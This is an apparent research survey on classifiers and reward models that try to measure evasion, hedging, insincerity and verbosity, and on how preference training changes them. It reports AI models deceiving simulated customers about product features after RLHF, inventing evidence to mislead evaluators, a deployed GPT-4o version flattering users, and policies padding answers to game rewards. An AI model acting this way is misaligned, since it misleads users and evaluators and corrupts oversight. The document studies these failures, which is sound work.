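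The winning team, TeleAI, had its language model choose one of the nine labels and then used the table to find the class, instead of asking the model directly whether an answer was clear. This can work even though the nine labels are harder to get right, because confusing dodging with deflection does no harm when both count as ambivalent. The top five teams all used prompted language models, while most systems built on fine-tuned encoders such as BERT scored around 0.75. The fine-tuned encoder had won on Wikipedia in 2024. The tasks differ, but the language models in the 2026 competition were also much newer, and the best teams gave them detailed definitions and examples.

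*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) found that both its own system and the human annotators mainly confused ambivalent answers with clear replies. These errors can cause evasive answers to be labelled as clear replies. In the first stage of the third-placed system, from *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, 24 per cent of the answers labelled as clear replies belonged to another class. A policy trained on such a classifier's scores could learn to write ambivalent answers that the classifier mislabels as clear.

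The classification treats "I don't know" as a clear non-reply, the same class as a refusal. This is reasonable for presidents, who usually have staff who can find the answer. But a developer who rewarded only clear replies would penalise a language model for admitting ignorance, even when the admission is sincere and correct. An implicit answer counts as ambivalent, although a listener may learn what he wanted from it. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the labels to certify whether a speaker is truthful, because they describe how clearly he responds.

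### Evasive answers in earnings calls

Company executives face similar questions from financial analysts when they present their results. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) sorts the executives' answers into three levels. A direct answer addresses the core of the question, an intermediate one gives related context but sidesteps the question, and a fully evasive one ignores it or refuses to answer. A pilot with five levels had a kappa below 0.5, so a narrow question did not guarantee agreement when the scale was too fine. With three levels, two people who labelled the same 100 answers reached a kappa of 0.835, and 10 of their 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level.

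Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled the training answers, and where they disagreed, these two and GPT-5.2 voted on which label was better. The three models applied different standards. On the disputed answers, Opus chose "direct" 53 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" 57 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on one model's labels would learn that model's threshold for evasion.

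Ma and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune Eva-4B, a classifier with 4 billion parameters, in two stages. After training on 60,000 answers where the two labellers agreed, it had a macro-F1 of 81.4 per cent against human labels. A second stage of 24,000 answers, which included the disputed ones, raised this to 84.9 per cent when a vote settled the disputes but lowered it to 80.6 per cent when Opus settled them alone. The higher score is about the same as those of Gemini 3 Flash (84.6) and Opus (84.4). With only 1,000 test answers, the differences are too small to rank the three, but the result shows that a small classifier can match the large models that labelled its training data.

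Eva-4B sometimes misclassified answers because they contained specific detail. When an analyst asked for a number and the executive listed concrete actions instead, the classifier tended to label the answer direct, while people labelled it intermediate. Specificity is easy to see and often a good sign, but a specific answer can still leave out the detail the questioner wanted. A reward for specific wording would also favour such answers.

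### Turning experts' edits into a reward for good writing

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used an existing collection of 1,282 edited paragraphs instead of asking people to define good writing. Language models had drafted the paragraphs, each 150 to 400 words long, and professional writers had edited them. The writers typically made about eight edits to a paragraph and scored it from 1 to 10 before and after. In a paragraph about a narrator waiting in a car during a storm, the writer cut a clause about the rain "drumming out a rhythm" that matched a heartbeat. The edits raised that paragraph's score from 3.3 to 7.0.

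Each edited paragraph gives a preference pair without further labelling, because the researchers assume that the edited version is better than the draft. The two versions also share the same subject and most of the same words, so the classifier has less opportunity to learn irrelevant differences. The 1,000 paragraphs set aside for training produced two kinds of example:

- 2,000 comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders so that position could not give away the answer
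- 2,000 single paragraphs, each with its score

The most accurate classifier, the Writing Quality Reward Model, is a fine-tuned version of the encoder ModernBERT-Large. It turns each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers. For single paragraphs, a small added layer converts the vector into a score from 1 to 10, and training reduces the score's squared error. For pairs, the model compares the two vectors, and training makes it more likely to choose the edited paragraph. Training on both kinds of example worked better than using either alone. The researchers also fine-tuned the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes including written explanations of why one paragraph was better, but even its best version was less accurate.

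To test the classifiers, the researchers combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts. The percentages below show how often each system picked the preferred text. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

| Dataset | What the pairs compare | Reward model | o3 | Pangram | GPT-4o with five examples |
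|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Published authors and AI imitations | 99.8 | 67.7 | 100.0 | 39.5 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 40.3 |
| Art or Artifice | Stories, mostly by AI | 80.6 | 85.4 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and student imitators | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.3 | 67.3 |
| LM Arena | AI responses that users voted on | 51.0 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
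| Average | | 74.3 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 54.3 |

The score of 74.3 per cent was clearly higher than those of the judges available at the time. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 40.9 per cent, and two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 51.7 and 46.0. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model, scored 60.5, although it scores 93 per cent on a standard benchmark for reward models.

However, the reward model's lead comes entirely from two of the five datasets. In Synthetic Mirror, the preferred text is always the human one, so the AI detector gets every pair right without judging quality. LAMP comes from the same collection of edited paragraphs that the reward model trained on. On each of the other three datasets, o3 was ahead, though by only 0.2 points on Style Mimic, and it averaged 70.8 per cent against the reward model's 66.3. The reward model is good at telling human prose from AI prose and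 at recognising the sort of improvement its editors made. The benchmark is weaker evidence that it judges writing in general better than a strong language model does.

### Choosing among revisions

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model for best-of-n sampling. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The researchers fine-tuned the same two models on the professional edits to list weak passages, propose a replacement for each and put the replacements into the text. The fine-tuned models produced 20 revisions of every draft. The researchers scored the revisions with the reward model and discarded any that scored below the draft.

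Nine professional writers tested the method. For each draft, three of them ranked the draft itself, a random revision from those that had passed the first filter, and the revision with the highest score. On average the top-scoring revision ranked 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26, where 1 is best. The top-scoring revision also had the best average rank in each of the three genres and for both models. The random revision ranked only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing the revision with the highest score.

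The writers agreed with the reward model on 66 per cent of comparisons overall, and on 72.2 per cent when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 80 per cent of the time when the gap was above 3 points, but only 55 per cent of the time when it was half a point or less. Larger gaps therefore predicted preferences more reliably, as they should with a well-calibrated score. GRPO would discard much of the information about the size of the gap, because it divides by the spread of the scores within each group.

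A revision can also score highly for prose while adding details that aren't in the draft. One draft, a memoir of a father who praised his child's first novel, scored 3.30, and its best revision scored 6.84. The revision is shorter and less sentimental, but it mentions "how much death loomed over me", which has no counterpart in the draft. Such additions may be harmless in a story, but a policy rewarded this way for answering factual questions could earn reward by inventing vivid details.

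The selected text also fell far short of expert writing, as Chakrabarty and colleagues say. They retrained the reward model with 180 more paragraphs, giving every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every published paragraph by a graduate writing student a 7.5. On new texts written from short prompts, the award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9, and the language models had medians from 4.8 to 6.6. When the prompts supplied detailed content, the best models of early 2025 reached about 7.0 and the students 8.6. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because the researchers had trained the reward model to give human authors high scores and it could already recognise AI text almost perfectly. Stronger models have since replaced all the language models tested.

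### How well the classifiers transfer

A policy in training writes about many subjects in many styles, so a classifier used as a reward has to work outside the genre it was trained on. In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) tested whether a hedge classifier could do this. They rebuilt the winning Wikipedia system from the 2010 competition and applied it to scientific abstracts and newspaper articles about genetically modified food. Two annotators labelled sentences with a kappa of 0.67, and the test set was the 153 sentences on which the annotators agreed.

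| Training data | F1 on similar text | F1 on texts about modified food |
|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.34 |

The classifier trained on both datasets did worst on the new texts. It found 93 per cent of the hedged sentences, but only 21 per cent of the sentences it flagged were hedged. About 24 per cent of the test sentences were hedged, so flagging every sentence would have been slightly better, with an F1 of 0.39.

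This was probably because the classifier had learned surface words. Its features came from phrases that annotators had marked, some as specific as "some of schumann's best choral writing", and fragments of such phrases also appear in many sentences that don't hedge. Long sentences contain more of these fragments. In the best version, wrongly flagged sentences averaged 35 words and sentences with missed hedges averaged 22. A policy trained against this classifier could improve its score by writing shorter sentences with as many hedges as before.

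Choi and colleagues used an older, simpler method, but the Wikimedia Foundation found a related problem with BERT. Its peacock model had a recall of 0.40 on articles that editors had tagged for peacock wording, but only 0.10 on those tagged as advertisements and 0.06 on those tagged for weasel words. Precision stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, so the model's flags were about equally reliable across the three groups. Because the model missed most of the advertisements, a policy rewarded for avoiding its flags could still write like an advertisement. The team planned to compare the model with a simple keyword search, which would have shown how much it relied on individual words, but closed the project without reporting a result.

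The reward model for writing similarly performs well on edited AI prose but no better than chance on LM Arena, where ordinary users voted on creative writing of 100 to 2,000 words. Noise in the votes explains part of the drop, but o3 still reached 59.6 per cent accuracy on the same pairs.

Evidence on evasion classifiers is more limited, because Thomas and colleagues tested only on US presidential interviews and Ma and colleagues only on earnings calls. Both groups warn that their results may not hold in other settings. Chatbot users also differ from interviewers and analysts, who expect the other side to have something to hide.

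### A justified "may"

A hedge classifier should flag every hedge, including those that are accurate. The biology half of the 2010 competition treated hedges as information for the reader, not as faults. Farkas and colleagues give the example of a medical finding that "raises the question of cystitis". The finding is certain but the diagnosis is not, so the hedge is right. A developer who used that classifier's output as a penalty would push the policy to state the diagnosis as a fact.

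Scientific writing would suffer in the same way. Choi and colleagues quote the linguist Greg Myers, who argued that an unhedged claim in a research article is probably not a statement of new knowledge. They also quote Watson and Crick, who wrote in 1953 that they wished "to suggest a structure" for DNA.

An evasion classifier should do better, because it also takes the question as input and is supposed to flag only answers that avoid it. None of these studies tested one on answers to patients, so the closest evidence comes from the earnings calls. Of Eva-4B's 152 errors, 52 per cent were direct answers that it marked as intermediate, meaning partly evasive. That is nearly a quarter of the roughly 333 direct answers in the test set. Ma and colleagues found that the misclassified answers were typically clear but had hedged wording. In one, an analyst asked whether something was still expected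 to occur, and the executive replied, "We do expect it to occur soon."

The definitions probably contributed to the error. They list conditional framing and hedges such as "I think" and "it's possible" as signs of an intermediate answer. Under those definitions, the honest answer about the tablet looks partly evasive, and "No, it won't" looks direct. To label the two correctly, a classifier would need information about how the drug affects people, which neither the question nor the answer contains.

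## Measuring insincerity, and how preference training changes it

The classifiers described so far use only the text. To measure insincerity, researchers also need an estimate of what the model treats as true, or of what its reader ends up believing. Experiments with such estimates suggest that training on user approval can make small models much less truthful. A later critique weakened this evidence by finding serious problems in one of the main studies.

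### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues start from two numbers for each statement. One is the model's belief p, the probability it gives to the statement being true. The other is its claim y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. Then

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / (standard deviation of p) × √(q(1 − q))

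where q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The quantity r is the point-biserial correlation, which is just the ordinary correlation when one of the variables has only two values. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model holds beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 about five statements. If it claims that the first three are true and the last two false, its mean belief is 0.767 for the statements it calls true and 0.200 for those it calls false. The standard deviation of the beliefs is 0.301 and q is 0.6, so r = 0.567 / 0.301 × 0.490 = 0.92, and the index is 0.08. The table compares this with other ways of answering.

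| Claims about the five statements | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, false, false | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| True, true, false, true, true | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| False, false, false, true, true | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| True, true, true, true, true | undefined | undefined |

The model in the third row always lies, and it gets the same index as the honest one. This is intended, because Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth. Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to distinguish the two. But a developer who rewarded a low index would reward lying as much as honesty.

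The model in the last row outputs "true" regardless of its belief, which looks like clear indifference. It has no score because there are no "false" claims to average. A model that almost always outputs "true" has a score, but the score is unstable because it depends on a few "false" claims. The formula also has no value of y for "I don't know".

Even an honest model rarely scores 0, because the index compares graded beliefs with yes-or-no claims. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it claimed whatever it thought more likely than not, its index would be 0.13. Because a correlation requires many statements, the index measures a model's overall tendency and cannot score a single response. To train a model to be more sincere, a developer would need a separate score for each response, such as the distance between the claim and the belief.

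Estimating p is the hardest part. Liang and colleagues ask the model a separate multiple-choice question, such as whether a product has a certain feature, and take p to be the probability of the first token of its answer. That probability is an output of the trained model, and it may change with the wording of the question. They acknowledge that it may not fully capture the model's uncertainty, and that the index currently works best for fairly simple assistant tasks.

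Their test gave GPT-4o a score of 0.987 and GPT-4o-mini 0.952, which suggests almost complete indifference to truth, but the high scores may come partly from the test's design. (The paper lists the correlations as −0.13 and −0.48, but these scores match −0.013 and −0.048.) The test used only scenarios in which the assistant had been told about a flaw, such as a fund's high risks, and y recorded whether it disclosed the flaw. An ideal assistant would have disclosed every flaw, so y would never have varied and the score would have been undefined. Beliefs probably varied little too, since the prompt stated each flaw as a fact, and low variation tends to weaken a correlation.

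Newer work tries other ways to measure what a model believes. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks the model to rate how firmly it is committed to its answer and how likely the answer is to be correct. This separates conviction from belief without using token probabilities, but a model that misleads users may also misreport its beliefs. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models generally used more reasoning tokens when told to lie or to bullshit than when told to answer truthfully. The pattern differed between models, and insincerity learned in training may not affect reasoning length in the same way as insincerity on request.

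### A judge for four kinds of misleading text

Because the index does not measure how an answer misleads, Liang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to check each answer for empty rhetoric, paltering, weasel words and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence). They also built BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios that combines 100 assistant roles with four versions of the background information (favourable, unfavourable, incomplete or absent) and six kinds of question. In one scenario, the assistant has to sell a used car whose engine misfires. GPT-4o-mini mentioned the misfires, then added that they "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars".

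To validate the judge, 1,200 people each assessed one answer for one kind of fault. Ten people answered each question, and there were 30 answers per fault. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

| Fault | People with people, alpha | Judge with human majority, kappa | Judge with human majority, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 0.41 | 70% |
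| Paltering | 0.11 | 0.39 | 70% |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 0.21 | 83% |

People agreed with each other little better than chance, as the editors did about slop. The judge did better, partly because it was compared with the majority answer of ten people. It always matched the majority when at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, so it seems reliable on obvious cases.

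The weasel-word figures are weaker than an accuracy of 83 per cent suggests, because a judge that flagged every answer would have been at least as accurate. The figures fit only one set of counts. Of the judge and the majority, one found weasel words in 28 of the 30 answers and the other in 25, and they agreed on just one answer that had none.

For paltering, the participants read only the user's question and the assistant's answer. They couldn't have known about a flaw that the assistant left out completely, so the study barely tests whether the judge detects serious omissions. In a follow-up, 300 people read the judge's reasoning and then said whether they agreed. They did in 89 to 96 per cent of individual responses, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that reading the reasoning probably swayed them.

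The judge's instructions also list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel wording, so the judge can mistake honest hedges for evasion, as evasion classifiers do. It found weasel words in 36 to 83 per cent of answers to questions of political opinion, depending on the model, and in 91 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's answers to bad-faith questions about conspiracy theories. These figures will include both evasion and appropriate caution.

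The same judge's ratings showed that changing only the prompt could increase misleading text. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step before answering, the reported rate of empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 per cent and the rate of paltering by 11.5 per cent. When the prompt required an assistant to serve both the user and a company with different interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

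### The Marketplace experiment

The clearest evidence on training comes from a simulated shop, where a customer chooses among three products and needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The customer sees only prices, while the assistant has a table of each product's features, sometimes with gaps. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, with the needed feature listed as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. A language model then classified what the assistant told the customer.

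The trained models were versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The papers call the training RLHF, but the feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It played the customer, compared pairs of conversations and chose the more satisfying one before learning whether the purchase met the customer's need. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons and trained the models on them with PPO or DPO. The reward therefore measured satisfaction at the end of the chat, which a confident "yes" increases.

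The table gives the percentage of answers claiming that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table said | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

Training made Llama-3-8b slightly more accurate about products that had the feature, and far less accurate when the product lacked it or the truth was unknown. Across the three conditions combined, the share of answers that matched the table fell from 71 to 44 per cent. Liang and colleagues conclude that training amplified deception most when the truth was unknown. That is correct if the increase is measured in percentage points or odds, but the rate of deception grew by a larger factor when the product lacked the feature (nearly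 sixfold) than when the truth was unknown (fourfold).

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues infer that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about the products. This inference depends on the multiple-choice measure of belief, but a simpler comparison that doesn't involve belief gives a similar result. The association between the information in the table and the assistant's claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 to 1.

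The o3-mini judge reported increases in all four faults after training.

| Fault | Marketplace | BullshitEval |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | +57.8% | +7.9% |
| Unverified claims | +55.6% | +9.4% |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8% | +9.4% |
| Weasel words | +26.8% | +9.9% |

The habits carried over to roles outside the shop, but much more weakly. On political questions, the increases were between 4 and 10 per cent.

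### Which faults cost the buyer anything

Liang and colleagues then estimated how much each fault hurt the customer. They set utility to 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who pays $400 when the cheapest suitable product costs $300 gets 0.75. They then used a linear regression to predict utility from the four faults. Each coefficient gives the change in utility when one fault is present and the others stay the same.

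| Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Paltering became the most harmful fault. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly named two models that had one. Afterwards, it recommended a third model, whose filter type was unspecified, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", and praised its price and popularity. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on customers' decisions, and its coefficients were, if anything, slightly positive.

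Training on a substance score that penalised only flowery language could improve the assistant's prose while customers still bought the wrong product. However, the regression shows only which faults correlate with bad purchases, not which ones cause them, and the buyers were probably simulated, as in most of *RLHS*. The shopping task also makes this result more likely, because it depends on one checkable feature. Empty rhetoric may do more harm where a reader's time or understanding is at stake.

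*RLHS* tested a preference-trained Llama-3-8b with 200 human participants, split between this model and one trained on feedback given after the outcome. Users of the first model rated it 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation. When they learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the rating fell to 2.65, and 64 per cent regretted their decision. Their average utility was −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. No group used the untrained model, so the study can't show how much of this came from training.

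The models are small and old (Llama-2 dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8b from 2024), and the researchers trained them on a single narrow task with one kind of feedback. The result shows what a reward for immediate satisfaction can do, but not how much of this happens in the training of current frontier models, which combines many rewards.

### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

Marketplace customers could not check the assistant's claims. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when evaluators can check them but have little time. They argued that ordinary RLHF teaches models to make wrong answers convincing without any developer intending it, and called this "U-Sophistry", with U for unintended.

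In the reading task, the policy, Llama-2-7B, answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on general votes on chatbot answers. In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs and received a reward for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that people tend to write. Afterward, 35 freelance readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

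| Setting | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model invented more plausible evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions that was harder to check by reading. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model and slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

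In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged the claim that this was ordinary RLHF. They had set out to build on the work and noticed that their trained copies each chose the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. They found the cause in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the options and the argument, without the story.

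Under those conditions the policy can't learn to be right and the reward model can't detect when it is, so the policy can only learn to sound right. Frankfurt expected bullshit when people have to talk about things they don't know, and the policy had to argue about stories it had mostly not seen.

The critics then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52 to about 50.

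They conclude that the missing text caused all the reward hacking in this setting, but their control run doesn't quite support that. When they kept the new model and hid the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell, so by their definition the hacking had stopped even with the text missing. The change of model or the added reasoning must have played some part. By the looser standard of Wen and colleagues, who treat a rising reward without better answers as a warning, the control run still looks like a failure.

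The critics did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. For programming, they point out that the experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code for reasons unrelated to fooling anyone. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they object that the paper gives little evidence of how often it happens in standard training on annotators' feedback, and that the effects it reports are probably inflated.

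Wen and colleagues replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information and cannot check long documents. They still regard the behaviour as unintended but grant that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these restrictions, and that judges in the earlier research it followed had other help checking arguments.

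The human results are still informative about the models tested, since evaluators did accept more wrong answers from them after training. But this was at least partly because the reward was computed without the evidence, so citing the percentages as typical of RLHF would be a mistake. A sincerity classifier that scored answers without their source material would have the same weakness, since it could only reward answers for sounding sincere.

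### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

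The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, as preference models do.

User ratings can be a useful signal, but giving them more weight in the total reward can make optimisation favour flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main reward but 0.5 lower on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer leads by 0.14, but if they make up 50 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.10.

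OpenAI's checks mostly missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, unsurprisingly, since it had been trained partly on what users like. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user data was positive. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

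This is stronger evidence than the laboratory studies that the problem can reach real users, but weaker evidence about its cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. It also did not measure the model's beliefs, so "disingenuous" describes only how the answers read.

### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward will make a model agree more with users' mistakes. They start from the same formula for the optimal policy as the battery example. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability a. Let M₁ be the average of exp(reward / β) over its agreeing responses and M₀ the average over its correcting ones. After training,

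probability of agreeing = a × M₁ / [a × M₁ + (1 − a) × M₀]

so agreement rises exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If a is close to 0, because the model is sure of the right answer whatever the user thinks, there is little to amplify.

When the KL penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose 80 per cent of the starting model's responses correct the user, and all of them score 1.0. Of the 20 per cent that agree with the user, nine in ten score 0.5 and one in ten, perhaps the most charming, score 2.0. Agreeing responses average only 0.65, so the reward seems to favour honesty. With the penalty's weight β set to 1, agreement falls from 20 to 17 per cent, but with β at 0.25 it rises to 58 per cent. A developer who compared average scores, or trained only lightly, would not see that rise.

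To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues had reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made the selected answers more sycophantic, and on the rest it made them less so. Preference training can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on the prompt.

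They also conjecture that the effect is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that agrees with it. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up data from users is riskier than ratings from independent annotators. That would fit both the GPT-4o case and the distinction Wen's critics draw.

### Measuring what the listener believes

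*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure, "belief misalignment", which compares a listener's beliefs with the facts before and after a conversation and doesn't use the model's own beliefs. Suppose a house has no garage, and a buyer thinks it equally likely to have one or not. If the seller's hints raise the buyer's belief in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9, the error on that point grows by 0.4. The score adds up such changes over all the relevant facts and divides the total by the number of the speaker's turns.

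The score can catch paltering, because it rises even when a true statement leaves a false impression. It also counts honest mistakes, so it measures deception by its effect and does not measure sincerity. A language model supplies the listener's beliefs. Across 60 dialogues, the score correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deceptiveness, compared with 0.67 for a judge that counted deceptive statements and 0.61 for one that counted false statements.

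Abdulhai and colleagues used the score to compare base models with instruction-tuned versions, whose training typically includes preference data. Higher scores mean the listener was more misled.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B base | Llama-3.1-8B tuned | Llama-3.1-70B base | Llama-3.1-70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
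| Asking for donations | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining over items | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Tuning made the models more misleading only when they were selling a house. Abdulhai and colleagues write that tuned models often became more deceptive in bargaining too, but in these figures the smaller model became less deceptive and the larger one did not change. Part of the increase when selling a house may come from skill, since they suggest that base models were less able to pursue the strategic side of the task. Tuning also involves much more than preference data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that data. These models date from 2024, but the pattern is consistent with the Marketplace result, where the assistant was also trying to make a sale and the customer could not see the facts.

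## Why reward models favour long answers

Preference training can also teach a model to write more than the question needs. Longer answers are often more complete, so people choose them somewhat more often than shorter ones. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward length itself, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Researchers have found several ways to weaken this verbosity bias, and some newer reward models are biased against long answers. But correcting for length does not make a reward model able to recognise an empty answer.

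### How a slight preference grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the process in three sets of preference data, using Llama-7B, which is now long out of date. WebGPT contains people's judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately worse one.

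| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens per answer after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the policy's gain in reward came from writing longer answers.

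The preference for length in the data was mild, but the reward models depended on it heavily, probably because length was the easiest pattern to learn. Singhal and colleagues found evidence for this by tracking the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model learned little from them. When the model did become confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. Wang and colleagues call traits like length "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses many human preferences into one number.

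Optimisation then magnifies the bias, as in the battery example. A 55.7 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.23, but at the KL weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, if two answers were equally likely before training, the optimal policy would produce the longer one about 300 times as often as the shorter. Training stopped far short of this optimum, but answers on WebGPT still more than doubled in length.

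They also trained a policy on a reward that ignored content completely:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, regardless of content. A panel of LLM judges then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model.

| Method | Win rate, WebGPT | Win rate, Stack | Win rate, RLCD |
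|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

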